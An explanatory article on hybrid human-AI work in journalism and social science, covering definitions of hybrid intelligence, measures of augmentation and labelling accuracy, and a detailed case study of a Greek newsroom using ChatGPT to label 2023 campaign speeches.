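# Human oversight of AI in journalism and social science: the hybrid intelligence model and its limits

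## What do "hybrid intelligence" and "human in the loop" mean?

Hybrid intelligence is an arrangement in which people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems share a task, aiming to achieve what neither would alone. In journalism and the social sciences, the AI system is now usually a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions, called prompts. Newsrooms, historians and social scientists use these models to sort documents, label passages, summarise and draft. People choose the question, check the output and take responsibility for what they publish, as a group of Greek journalists, data scientists and a political scientist did when they used ChatGPT to analyse campaign speeches from 2023. A human in the loop is a person who must approve, correct or reject the model's output before anyone uses it.

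Both expressions are older than ChatGPT, and researchers have given each of them several meanings that fit together badly.

### Definitions of hybrid intelligence

In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) define the term as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence. They set three conditions: people and machines work on the task together, with each depending on what the other does; they achieve a better result than either could alone; and both keep improving by learning from each other. Their example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned from the moves of human experts and later played moves that world-class players had not imagined. Those players then changed their own style. Dellermann and colleagues distinguish this from the usual human-in-the-loop machine learning, in which people label training examples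 to produce a better model.

A year later, in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) emphasized the purpose of combining human and machine intelligence. They define it as augmenting human intellect "instead of replacing" it, and reaching goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. They too want to go beyond human-in-the-loop machine learning, to reciprocity between the person and the machine.

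*Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) objects that requiring mutual learning excludes most systems that combine human and artificial intelligence. Its example is Teachable Machine, a tool with which a user trains a classifier by giving it examples and judging its answers, but learns nothing new. A newsroom that corrects a commercial chatbot's labels usually does not meet the requirement either, because the corrections do not change the underlying model.

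Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, narrow the term differently. They call intelligence hybrid only when the person's judgement could not have had the same content without the machine. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay meets that test. They call the case of a radiologist who examines a mammogram flagged by software complementary, because she could have reached the same view unaided. On their test, a political scientist who reads the speeches and then checks a model's labels also does complementary work. One who knows a thousand speeches only through the model's summaries is closer to the surgeon, and would struggle to notice what the summaries left out.

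Journalism scholars use the word "hybrid" even more loosely. *A Question of Design* (Gutierrez Lopez, Porlezza and colleagues, 2022) studies the BBC and The Times under the heading of "hybrid journalism" and reports the complaint that "hybrid" can stand for anything complex. Some looseness is useful, though. If a better result is the aim of pairing people with AI and not part of the definition, researchers still have to measure whether a particular pairing achieves it.

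### Assistance, augmentation and synergy

*More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) describes AI assistance as the AI providing support while the person keeps control and responsibility. This description covers their roles, not whether the work gets better.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" to mean that a person performs better with AI than alone, and "synergy" to mean that the pair performs better than either alone. They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which people saw an AI prediction and then made the final decision. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. This was augmentation without synergy, because the pair did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people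 alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

The hotel review result is closer to the average than the bird result. Across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found an augmentation effect of 0.64 and a synergy effect of −0.23, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, the pair did better than the person alone by a fair margin, and did worse, by a smaller margin, than whichever of the two was better alone. Those experiments mostly used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, ran the same analysis for generative AI alone and found the same pattern, with effects of 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. The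 synergy figure is based on only 171 of their 1,955 measurements, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small human audits. The experiments vary so much that neither average predicts how a given newsroom will fare. Pairs in which the person and the AI handled different sub-tasks did better on both measures, though that comparison was exploratory.

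Where an organisation cannot hand the whole task to a machine for legal or ethical reasons, augmentation is a more relevant test than synergy. A newspaper that must have a named editor answer for each article is plausibly in that position. An editor who reports that staff work better with a model than without it has shown only augmentation. To claim synergy, she would also need to show that staff with the model outperform the model alone.

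### Where the person stands

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to at least three origins, in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation the human prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises the consequential act, and in machine learning the human's responses become training data. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that describing a person as "in", "on" or next to a loop conveys little about who controls what.

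Baum and Laux keep the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no output would take effect, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the output would take effect anyway but the person could stop or change it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. For work with texts, it also helps to ask whether the person acts before, alongside or after the model, or supervises it.

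Before the model runs, someone picks the texts, frames the question, writes the definitions and words the prompt. These choices determine what counts as an answer and have a large effect on the results. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that much of what looks like labelling error, by people or by models, is ambiguity that researchers introduced when they turned a concept into written rules. But even good preparation cannot guarantee how the model will treat an unforeseen passage, and a flaw in the definitions can be hard to see later. A simulation in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) shows why. The true definition of a protest excludes violent events, but the written instructions omit this exclusion, so the simulated human coders count violent events as protests. The simulated model does the same, apart from a fixed rate of random mistakes. If that rate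 is one in ten, the model and humans agree nine times in ten whether or not the instructions are complete, so comparing their labels will never reveal the omission. Real coders might draw on their own knowledge and question the omission, which the simulation does not allow for.

Working beside the model means taking turns with it. van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining*, built such a procedure, HyEnA, for comments by 26,293 Dutch citizens on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions:

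1. An algorithm picks comments that differ as much as possible from those an annotator has already read, and the annotator writes down each new argument.
2. Other annotators judge whether pairs of arguments amount to the same thing. The software chooses the most informative pairs for them and labels the rest itself.
3. The software selects or writes one sentence to represent each group of arguments.

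HyEnA covered a wider range of opinion than a fully automated method, with higher precision, and took less human effort than an expert analysis of the same data. It also found arguments that the experts had missed. The annotator can redirect the work while it is under way, but the algorithm chooses which comments she reads, so she has no control over the ones she never sees. HyEnA also highlights the most likely stance of each comment before she has marked one, which can cause anchoring, where seeing a suggestion pulls a person's judgement towards it.

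A reviewer who checks a model's output can block a bad sentence or correct a wrong label, but she cannot restore a relevant speech the model missed unless she goes back to the sources. Mitchell and colleagues add that long generated text often has no single correct answer to check against, and that people who must repeatedly approve output stop paying close attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes this worse. A person who must click "approve" and does so without looking provides no oversight, but is still in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition.

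Finally, a supervisor above the model sets limits, inspects samples and can halt the whole process. This is the only position that scales to very large collections, but individual errors surface late, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes. Small samples also often miss errors. If 1 label in 100 is wrong and the supervisor checks 50 at random, there is about a 60% chance that she finds no errors. A weekly check before publication can still stop that week's wrong labels, whereas a check after publication can only improve the next week's.

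### Coding and how researchers score it

Much of the work that people and models share in these fields is coding, which here means assigning labels to passages of text, not programming. Coders follow a codebook, a written list of labels with definitions and examples. To score a model, researchers compare its labels with reference labels, often called gold labels, which people have assigned to a subset of the texts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) tells researchers to keep that subset out of the prompts and any training data, because the score will overstate the model's accuracy if the model has already seen the answers.

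Reference labels are human decisions, and people disagree about how to label the same item. For *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, three trained annotators labelled 1,698 items in sixteen categories, and a label counted as correct when two of the three chose it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 100 paragraphs from speeches promise a tax cut. Human coders find the promise in 5 and mark it absent in 95. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference labels, which here are the human coders' labels. A rule that ignores the text and always answers "absent" is 95% accurate, but it finds none of the promises. This 95% is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, and accuracy is evidence of skill only when it exceeds the baseline. A model that finds 4 of the 5 promises and wrongly flags 2 other paragraphs labels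 97 paragraphs correctly, so its accuracy is only two percentage points above the baseline.

Inter-coder agreement, meaning how often coders who work separately choose the same label, suffers from the same inflation, so researchers usually correct it for chance. One common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels that match, and p_e is the share that would match if each coder assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall rates of "present" and "absent". For the rule that always answers "absent", p_o and p_e are both 0.95, so κ is 0. For the model, p_o is 0.97 and p_e is 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.95, or 0.896, so κ is about 0.71. Kappa therefore separates the two far better than accuracy does. However, it can be misleading when a label is very rare. In *Not in My Backyard*, kappa drops to 0.00 in some categories with fewer than five positive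 cases because there are so few cases, not because the annotators were careless.

Real collections often have far more items in some categories than in others. In one codebook that *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines, 60.5% of the statements about European summits are merely descriptive, so a coder who always answered "descriptive" would be right about 60% of the time. The test sample for the same codebook was designed to include about 100 documents per category, 321 in all, and the same strategy would be right less than a third of the time on that sample. An accuracy figure therefore has to be compared with this baseline, which depends on how the researcher drew the sample.

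### Labelling and interpreting

In an invented campaign speech, the speaker says, "They had their forty years; now it is our turn." If a codebook defines the label "attack on opponents" as any statement that blames a rival party for a specific failure, the label is "absent" because the line mentions no failure. Another codebook might have a label for dividing society into "us" and "them", and that label would be "present". In both cases the answer follows from the definition, so two careful coders should agree on it, and a researcher can mark a model's answer right or wrong.

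In interpretive analysis, an analyst works out what the line means, to whom and in what context. "They" could be the rival party, a handful of families, or everyone who has held office, including the speaker's own predecessors. "Our turn" could promise better government or a share of the spoils, and party veterans may hear it differently from first-time voters. The analyst can defend more than one of these readings from the rest of the speech, the audience and the country's history. She may also have to examine how her own position shapes the reading she prefers. This practice is called reflexivity, and reflexive thematic analysis is built on it.

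The boundary between labeling and interpretation is not sharp. A coder who wonders whether "forty years" is itself an accusation has already begun to interpret. When coders apply a fixed label differently, the usual remedy is a clearer rule, but a rule that forced analysts to read the line the same way might remove what they wanted to study.

The definitions of hybrid intelligence are hard to apply to interpretation. Dellermann and colleagues expected the approach to succeed on complex problems with "no specific ground truth", and interpretation is one such problem. Yet their definition also requires a better result than the person or machine could reach separately, and measuring synergy in Vaccaro and colleagues' sense requires a score for the person, the model and the pair. Analysts can compare readings by the evidence behind them or by how much of the text they explain, but they have no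 reference labels for scoring all three.

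## How did a Greek newsroom analyse election speeches with ChatGPT?

Greece held two general elections in 2023, on 21 May and 25 June. iMEdD (the incubator for Media Education and Development), a journalism organisation in Athens, wanted to show readers what the party leaders talked about in their campaign speeches, and in what tone. It worked with Datalab, a data science group at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, and Antonis Galanopoulos, a doctoral candidate in political science there. ChatGPT labelled every paragraph of 171 speeches, people checked the labels, and iMEdD published the results during the campaign.

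Members of the team later wrote two papers about the project. *Towards Hybrid Intelligence in Journalism* (Troboukis, Kiki and colleagues, 2024) describes the workflow and its lessons for newsrooms. *AgoraSpeech* (Sermpezis, Karamanidis and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting dataset, which is free to download and shows the model's labels and the reviewed labels side by side. The *Journal of Computational Social Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the *AgoraSpeech* preprint in 2026. The published dataset still has 171 speeches and more than 31,000 annotations, according to iMEdD's *From newsroom experiment to research benchmark*.

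The team wanted to test the model as well as report on the campaign, and had concluded early on that it did not have enough people to do the analysis by hand. *An experimental collaboration between humans and artificial intelligence*, iMEdD Lab's launch announcement, calls ChatGPT an "assistant" to eight journalists, a political scientist, three data scientists, two IT specialists and a data visualisation expert.

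### Preparing the speeches

The team included speeches that leaders gave in public, before an audience, during the official campaign, provided they lasted at least 15 minutes and the full text or a recording was available. Kyriakos Velopoulos of the Greek Solution party gave no such speeches, so the team used his opening remarks at press conferences and warned readers not to compare him directly with the others. The team excluded Yanis Varoufakis from the analysis after the May election because his party won no seats. The analysis covered 105 speeches before the first vote and 66 before the second.

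Of the leaders, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis and Alexis Tsipras, who led the main opposition party SYRIZA, account for 89 of the speeches and 57% of the paragraphs. An overall accuracy figure therefore mostly describes how the model did on their speeches.

Journalists collected the texts, mainly from party press offices, and used Transkriptor, an automatic transcription tool, when only a recording existed. They split each text into thematic paragraphs unless the party had already divided it by topic. This produced 5,279 paragraphs, averaging 136 words each. Varoufakis's paragraphs averaged 238 words, so each label covered much more text.

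Another program, DeepL, then translated everything into English, because the ChatGPT model of the time handled Greek poorly. *Political speech analysis with AI*, by Troboukis, also lists an automatic correction of grammar and syntax, which neither paper mentions. Each step could change the material ChatGPT analysed. A transcript loses the tone of voice that marks a remark as sarcastic, and a translation can lose a political allusion.

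### What the team asked the model

A script sent each paragraph to gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model that the team used throughout, and asked it to perform six tasks.

| Task | Required answer | What reviewers did with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism or agenda | "criticism" or "political agenda" | Replaced the label |
| Topic | One of 33 topics, or "other" | Replaced the label |
| Sentiment | A number from −1 to 1 | Deleted the number |
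| Polarization | A number from 0 to 1 | Replaced it with 0, 0.6 or 0.9 |
| Populism | A number from 0 to 1 | Replaced it with 0, 0.6 or 0.9 |
| Named entities | A list of people, groups, parties, places and dates | Merged variant spellings of the same name |

The journalists drew up the 33 topics, which range from abstention to tourism. The data scientists automated the prompts, and the team settled their wording by trial and error. The speeches often mentioned Tempi, the site of a train collision that killed 57 people, but in early test runs the model classified those passages as being about the economy. The team used its local knowledge to add a sentence to the topic prompt explaining what "Tempi" meant.

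Galanopoulos wrote the definitions of polarization and populism because the team did not want to rely on what the model had learned about those words in training. iMEdD Lab's *How we analyze the campaign speeches of political leaders* prints both in full. He defines polarizing speech as speech that reduces politics to two irreconcilable camps, treats the opponent as an enemy, leaves no middle ground and has a strong emotional side. He treats populism as a neutral term. A speech is populist only if "the people" are central to it and it sets them against an elite.

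This definition of populism fits the prompt poorly. Its two necessary criteria are either met or not, but ChatGPT had to score how populist a text was from 0 to 1, and the definition doesn't explain what a score of 0.4 would mean. The definition also describes a discourse that regularly invokes the people, which is hard to establish from one paragraph. Sermpezis and colleagues acknowledge that cutting speeches into paragraphs removes context that both concepts depend on.

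Troboukis and colleagues say they left the speaker's name out of the prompts for polarization and populism to get around a bias in the model, "especially towards left-wing rhetoric". The precaution was sensible and easy, but it only partly hides the speaker, since a paragraph that attacks New Democracy, the governing party, clearly does not come from its leader. Neither paper compares scores with and without names or gives error rates for each leader, so the size of the bias is unknown. Anyone with the dataset could calculate the error rates.

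For the topic task, by contrast, the team supplied the leader's name and party as useful context. The two papers disagree about whether the prompt for the criticism-or-agenda task named the leader. Troboukis and colleagues report that it did, but the prompt that Sermpezis and colleagues print mentions only "a Greek politician". A researcher repeating that task would have to guess which version produced the labels.

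### How the reviewers worked

Reviewers read every paragraph in the original Greek alongside the model's answer, so they could catch errors that came from the translation. At least two journalists checked the topic and criticism-or-agenda labels. Troboukis and colleagues say the political scientist and one journalist reviewed sentiment, polarization and populism, but Sermpezis and colleagues say the journalists reviewed sentiment and the political scientist reviewed the other two. The reviewers also filled in answers where the model had returned nothing usable, including for 140 paragraphs in the criticism-or-agenda task and 88 in the populism task.

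The journalists had rules for doubtful cases. They classified a paragraph with equal amounts of criticism and programme as agenda, since leaders often present a policy by contrasting it with a rival's. They classified a paragraph on several issues under the most prominent one. The "elections" topic covered appeals to vote a certain way, arguments about proportional representation and general campaign talk that didn't address any other issue.

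The published prompts contain none of these rules. They gave the model only the word "elections" in a list, while the journalists used a broad definition of the topic. It became the most common one, with a quarter of all paragraphs. Some of the topics the journalists corrected were probably reasonable answers to the prompt. Reviewers also moved many paragraphs from "other" to a specific topic, which fits this explanation but could equally mean that the model was bad at the task.

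The team checked named entities less thoroughly. For names that appeared at least twice in the speeches, it built a lexicon that mapped the different forms of each name to one standard form. Troboukis and colleagues call the model's performance on named entities exceptional, but neither paper gives an accuracy figure.

### What the correction rules do to the averages

The reviewers sorted the scores into bands and checked whether each paragraph was in the right band, not whether its exact score was right. For sentiment, scores up to −0.34 were negative, scores from −0.33 to 0.33 were neutral, and higher scores were positive. For polarization and populism, scores from 0 to 0.5 were "no/low", scores from 0.51 to 0.8 were "medium", and scores from 0.81 to 1 were "high".

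The team deleted sentiment scores that fell in the wrong band instead of replacing them, because it did not want its own numbers in the average that would classify a whole speech as positive, neutral or negative. In the final data, 343 paragraphs (6.5%) have no sentiment score.

Deleting a wrong score also removes its paragraph from the speech's average. Suppose a speech has ten paragraphs, five that deserve a score of 0.6 and five that deserve −0.6, so the correct average is 0. If one of the negative paragraphs is a sarcastic attack that the model scores at 0.6, the average rises to 0.12. Deleting that paragraph lowers the average to 0.07, which reduces the error by less than half and still leaves the average too high. If the model's mistakes were equally likely in both directions, they would roughly cancel out, but sarcasm would tend to push the scores one way.

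This is hard to check from the dataset. Sermpezis and colleagues observe that the spread of sentiment looks similar before and after review, but that is to be expected, because the reviewed column is just the model's scores without the ones reviewers rejected. The reviewers must have had a correct category in mind when they rejected a score, but the dataset does not record it.

For polarization and populism, the team replaced wrong scores instead. Wrongly scored paragraphs that belonged in the medium band received 0.6 and those that belonged in the high band received 0.9, the mean scores in those bands. Those that belonged in "no/low" received 0, because most scores in that band were already close to 0. Replacement suits these two tasks better than deletion, because polarized paragraphs are rare and deletion would have discarded the ones the model had missed.

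The replacement values can still change an average noticeably. In a speech of 31 paragraphs, the average length in the project, changing one populism score from 0.6 to 0 lowers the speech's average by about 0.02, and the average across all the speeches is only 0.07. Corrected paragraphs also pull the average down slightly because they are set to exactly 0, while paragraphs the model itself placed in the low band keep their small positive scores.

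More than half of the overall populism average of 0.07 comes from these low scores, which the model assigned and reviewers checked only for being between 0 and 0.5. Only about 3% of paragraphs, or 158, scored above that band, and even if all of them scored 0.9, they would contribute less than 0.03 to the average. Sermpezis and colleagues found that Mitsotakis and Velopoulos both avoided typically populist language completely, yet their averages are 0.02 and 0.05. That difference comes from the model's fine gradations rather than human judgement.

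The share of paragraphs in the medium and high bands is a sounder measure because a person decided each case. iMEdD Lab's public results page, *A special edition of iMEdD for the general elections in Greece*, uses that share to chart polarization and populism over the campaign, but its sentiment dials use averages.

### Accuracy against the majority baseline

Both papers define accuracy as the share of paragraphs in which the reviewers left the model's answer unchanged. They also report the majority baseline for each task.

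| Task | Baseline, Troboukis and colleagues | Accuracy, Troboukis and colleagues | Baseline, Sermpezis and colleagues (preprint) | Accuracy, Sermpezis and colleagues (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 40% | 94.2% | 40% | 93% |
| Criticism or agenda | 61% | 89.3% | 61% | 89% |
| Topic | 26% | 61.7% | 25% | 61% |
| Polarization | 86% | 87.4% | 88% | 88% |
| Populism | 96% | 89.8% | 97% | 93% |

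In the preprint, the model was 93% accurate on both sentiment and populism, but only on sentiment did it do better than giving the same answer every time. Always answering "positive" would get 60 of every 100 sentiment labels wrong, compared with the model's 7. The model also got 7 of every 100 populism labels wrong, more than the 3 that would be wrong if the answer were always "no/low".

An accuracy of 93% on populism means that reviewers changed ChatGPT's answer for about 370 of the 5,279 paragraphs. Answering "no/low" every time would have been wrong for about 158. Some of the 370 were blanks rather than wrong answers, but subtracting all 88 blanks that reviewers filled still leaves about 280.

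A journalist looking for populist passages might still prefer a model that raises many false alarms to a rule that finds nothing. Whether gpt-3.5-turbo was useful in that way depends on how many of the 158 it found, which neither paper reports. Only about 158 paragraphs ended up in the medium or high bands, so at least 210 of the 370 changed ones must have ended up in "no/low". Most of those must be false alarms, even if they include every blank.

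The model did no better than the baseline on polarization in the preprint, and beat it by 1.4 percentage points in the earlier chapter. Both papers conclude that the model may not be suitable for detecting polarization or populism without supervision, and the figures support this conclusion.

The 61% accuracy on topics is harder to judge. It is far above the baseline for 33 categories, but journalists still changed about two labels in five, more than the roughly 30% the team had estimated after the first 20 speeches. Troboukis and colleagues later trained RoBERTa, an older type of language model, on the human labels, and it did only slightly better. The errors may therefore come as much from overlapping topics as from a weak model. The team would now let ChatGPT name each paragraph's theme freely and then match it to the list.

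### Why "left unchanged" may flatter the model

Each reviewer saw the model's answer before forming her own. If she was unsure, it was easiest to leave the answer unchanged, and the papers count every unchanged answer as correct. Experiments give some reason to expect that seeing a machine's suggestion sways reviewers towards it. The published figures are acceptance rates, and they equal accuracy only if the reviewers would have chosen the same labels on their own.

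Even careful reviewers could overstate the model's accuracy. If one paragraph in ten could reasonably count as either criticism or agenda, reviewers would accept whichever of the two labels the model chose. Someone coding those paragraphs without seeing the model's label would choose the other one about half the time, which would lower the model's measured accuracy by about five percentage points. Having two journalists check each paragraph does not solve this problem, because both were verifying the same suggestion. Neither paper reports inter-coder agreement.

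Refining the prompts by trial and error may also have raised the accuracy figures. The papers do not describe a separate set of speeches for this step, so the figures may include paragraphs the team had used to adjust its prompts. The bands are also wide enough that a polarization score of 0.5 counts as correct for a paragraph that should have scored 0.

None of this makes the labels bad. They went through far more human checking than most newsrooms could manage, and the reviewers corrected about two topics in five, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But ChatGPT's measured performance is inflated by an unknown amount, which could differ between tasks and is probably largest for the vaguest concepts.

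### Where the two papers differ

The accuracy figure for populism rises from 89.8% in the chapter to 93% in the preprint, possibly because the dataset grew. Sermpezis's *LLMs for political speech analysis* gives the chapter's accuracy figures alongside a count of 4,920 paragraphs from the same 171 speeches, 359 fewer than in the final dataset.

Those extra paragraphs cannot account for the whole rise from 89.8% to 93%. The reviewers had accepted about 4,418 of the 4,920 answers (89.8%). Even if they had also accepted all 359 answers added later, the total would be 4,777 of 5,279, or 90.5%. To reach 93%, the team must also have revised some labels or counted matches differently, but neither paper explains this. The conclusion about populism holds either way, because the model falls short of the baseline in both papers.

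The papers also conflict on whether the model overestimated or underestimated polarization. Troboukis and colleagues write that it overestimated both polarization and populism. Sermpezis and colleagues compared the labels before and after review and found that the model had underestimated polarization, putting more paragraphs in the "no/low" band than the reviewers did. Yet later in their paper they say, in nearly the same words as Troboukis and colleagues, that the model overestimates both. The comparison is stronger evidence than the general remark because it rests on a count. If the comparison is right, a newsroom that published the raw output would have reported too little polarization and too much populism.

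In a smaller discrepancy, Troboukis and colleagues seem to have accidentally swapped two average scores. The chapter gives 0.2 for populism and 0.1 for polarization, while the dataset has 0.07 for populism and 0.16 for polarization.

### What the newsroom gained

iMEdD had the results for each speech within a day, and Troboukis and colleagues report that the whole procedure sometimes took only three hours. The leaders gave two or three speeches a day on average, so a slower method would have fallen behind the campaign. The team did not time the same work without the model, and people still had to read all 717,718 words. The saving must have come largely from confirming or changing an answer instead of writing one from scratch, which is also what exposes a reviewer to anchoring.

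The speed mattered because the main finding contradicted commentators' predictions of a polarized campaign with a good deal of populism. In the reviewed labels, 88% of paragraphs fell in the "no/low" band for polarization and 97% for populism. On 10 May, eleven days before the first vote, Galanopoulos was already reporting on iMEdD Lab that a typical populist strategy was absent, so readers could still weigh the finding against what they were hearing elsewhere.

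Dimitris Koutsoumbas of the Communist Party gave the most polarized speeches, with 22% of his paragraphs in the medium or high bands, compared with 6% for Mitsotakis. Tsipras used some populist language before the May election and almost none before the June one.

The finding is better supported for populism than for polarization. The model tended to overestimate populism, so errors the reviewers missed would mostly have made the campaign look more populist than it was, yet the measured level was still low. The model tended to underestimate polarization, if the comparison of labels is right, so missed errors would have pushed the result towards the one the team reported.

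"Low" also refers to the project's own scale, where the bottom band covers half the range. The team had not scored earlier Greek campaigns the same way. Lamprini Rori, a political scientist who commented on the results for iMEdD, saw a clear fall in polarization from previous elections but noted that comparable data were limited. The project covered only speeches, and a leader who is restrained in a speech may be less so in a television interview.

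Migration is the best example of what the people and the model each contributed. On 14 June 2023 a fishing boat carrying hundreds of refugees and migrants sank off Pylos, in southern Greece. The topic labels helped the team see quickly that migration, which most leaders had barely mentioned, was now entering their speeches. Tsipras had not raised it in any campaign speech until the last week before the June vote. Mitsotakis had mentioned it more than anyone else, though it made up only 2% of his programme. The labels could show how often he raised the subject, but a person had to read the passages to see that he presented it purely as a question of border protection and national security.

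The model is long out of date. Sermpezis and colleagues expected newer versions to handle Greek directly and need less careful prompting. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested nine newer models on the criticism-or-agenda task, and the best agreed with the AgoraSpeech labels 92.4% of the time, against 89% for gpt-3.5-turbo. He used a sample of 500 paragraphs and his own prompt, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. They probably understate the improvement, because the reference labels are gpt-3.5-turbo's answers, corrected by reviewers who could see them. If a reviewer left a doubtful answer unchanged in 2023, a newer model that chooses the other label is marked wrong.

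## How do newsrooms divide work between journalists and models?

The Greek team used the model for one stage of a story, labelling speeches that journalists had already collected and split into paragraphs. Other newsrooms use models at nearly every stage, from spotting a lead to writing the social media post. The Cronkite School's *A Field Report* catalogues 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Most speed up routine work such as transcription, translation, summaries and first drafts. Some let reporters cover material that nobody had time for before, such as public meetings. The catalogue includes only projects that newsrooms have made public, so it probably misses some failures.

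### How many journalists use AI

The most careful figures come from the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, which surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. Of these, 56% used AI for their work at least once a week, 27% used it less often and 16% had never used it.

Journalists most often used AI for language tasks rather than reporting. At least once a month, 49% used it for transcription or captioning, 33% for translation, and 30% for grammar checking or copy-editing. Fewer used it for story research (22%), headlines and other parts of articles (16%), fact-checking or verification (12%), or first drafts (10%).

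These figures depend heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers counted any kind of AI, including rule-based automation, and got the 56% by showing journalists a list of 31 tasks. When they first asked simply how often journalists worked with AI, the answers were lower. The breakdown by gender must come from this simpler question, because weekly use of 36% for men and 30% for women cannot average 56%. Many journalists apparently don't think of a captioning tool as AI unless prompted.

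Later surveys found fewer journalists who avoid AI altogether. Cision, a company that sells software to public relations firms, surveys journalists every year. Press Gazette's *How journalists are using AI in 2026* reports that 21% use no AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. The most common uses were brainstorming (48%), research and fact-checking (43%), and transcription or summaries (41%). Gazette Info's *IA dans les rédactions* reports that the survey covered more than 2,000 journalists in 19 countries and territories, and that 27% used AI for the writing itself. It also reports that 53% used generative AI the year before, but Cision's own figure implies 67%, so use rose by either 26 or 12 percentage points. In Australia, Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* reports that 54% of 803 journalists used AI, up from 37% in 2024.

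In the UK survey, however, 62% of journalists saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, and only 15% saw it as a large or very large opportunity. Mayhew (2026) reports in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* that journalists are still resisting the technology.

### Finding leads and searching documents

A model can monitor far more sources than a reporter can. WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, reports that Cleveland.com, which shares a newsroom with the Plain Dealer newspaper, uses AI to identify stories. The model suggests stories, and a journalist decides which to pursue. A bad suggestion wastes some of her time but doesn't harm readers. She is much less likely to notice a good story the model missed.

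*Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) describes Cheatsheet, one of the newspaper's tools for searching documents, which looks like a spreadsheet. A reporter uploads material such as police records or a politician's statements and applies a "recipe", a tested procedure for a task such as extracting quotes, summarising or classifying. Each recipe adds a column of results, with a label reminding the reporter to verify them.

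Cheatsheet grew out of New York Times reporters' need to search transcripts from an election-interference group. The group's members never said outright that they planned to spread misinformation, so ordinary search wasn't enough. Digiday's *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy* describes how the newspaper used semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of by exact words.

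*The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the newspaper's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes a much larger search. The US Justice Department had released about 3 million pages, 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images and videos about Jeffrey Epstein. The Times built an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, to answer reporters' questions about the files and cite the documents it used. Reporters must treat the output as "leads, not facts" and check every quote or finding against the primary evidence.

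This rule works well for a quote, which the reporter can check by reading the document, but it is harder to apply to a count. For a story on sexualised deepfakes made by the chatbot Grok, the Times collected 525,000 images and ran one model to detect women and another to detect sexualised content. It concluded that at least 41% of the posts likely contained sexualised images of women. Confirming such a figure requires reference labels for a random sample, not just a look at a few striking images. The entry gives no error rate for either model.

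The newspaper's analysis of Donald Trump's speeches has the same difficulty. Cheatsheet scored more than six million words for themes such as rambling and profanity, and reporters then vetted a set of examples. Vetting shows that the published examples are sound, but a claim that Trump's speech has changed over a decade also depends on the model scoring old and new speeches equally well.

### Transcribing, translating and verifying

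A model transcribes a recording, and the reporter can replay any passage she wants to quote. The Reuters Institute suggests that journalists use AI more for tasks like this because errors matter less there than in fact-checking or breaking news. A mistake in a passage she doesn't replay can still mislead her about what is worth quoting.

A translation is harder to check, because the reporter who needs it often can't read the original. iMEdD's reviewers could compare ChatGPT's labels with the Greek speeches. But a Times reporter who uses Cheatsheet to translate social media posts about protests in Turkey, one of Nguyen's examples, may need a colleague who reads Turkish to check a quotation before she publishes it.

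In verification, models are more useful for gathering evidence than for deciding what it proves. For *This could save us months of work*, Cifliku and Heuer (2025) interviewed eight investigative journalists in Germany. Two wanted software that compares old and new versions of a web page to detect tampering. Another wanted better tools for working out where a photograph was taken, since finding one house in Gaza can take hours. Cifliku and Heuer conclude that people would still have to validate the results of automated fact-checking, which struggles to tell complex facts from trivial ones.

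### Drafting and editing

Automated articles are much older than ChatGPT. News organisations have long produced weather, sports and financial reports by filling templates from databases, as Peña-Fernández, Meso-Ayerdi and colleagues (2023) recount in *Without journalists, there is no journalism*. An editor can test a template thoroughly before using it hundreds of times. A language model writes something new each time, so an editor has to check each article to get the same assurance.

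The New York Times forbids its journalists to use AI to draft an article or significantly revise one, according to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*. By contrast, Cleveland.com's editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and filled the post in January 2026, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2026). The job advertisement, Advance Local's *AI Rewrite Specialist*, describes turning reporters' notes, quotes and multimedia into finished stories.

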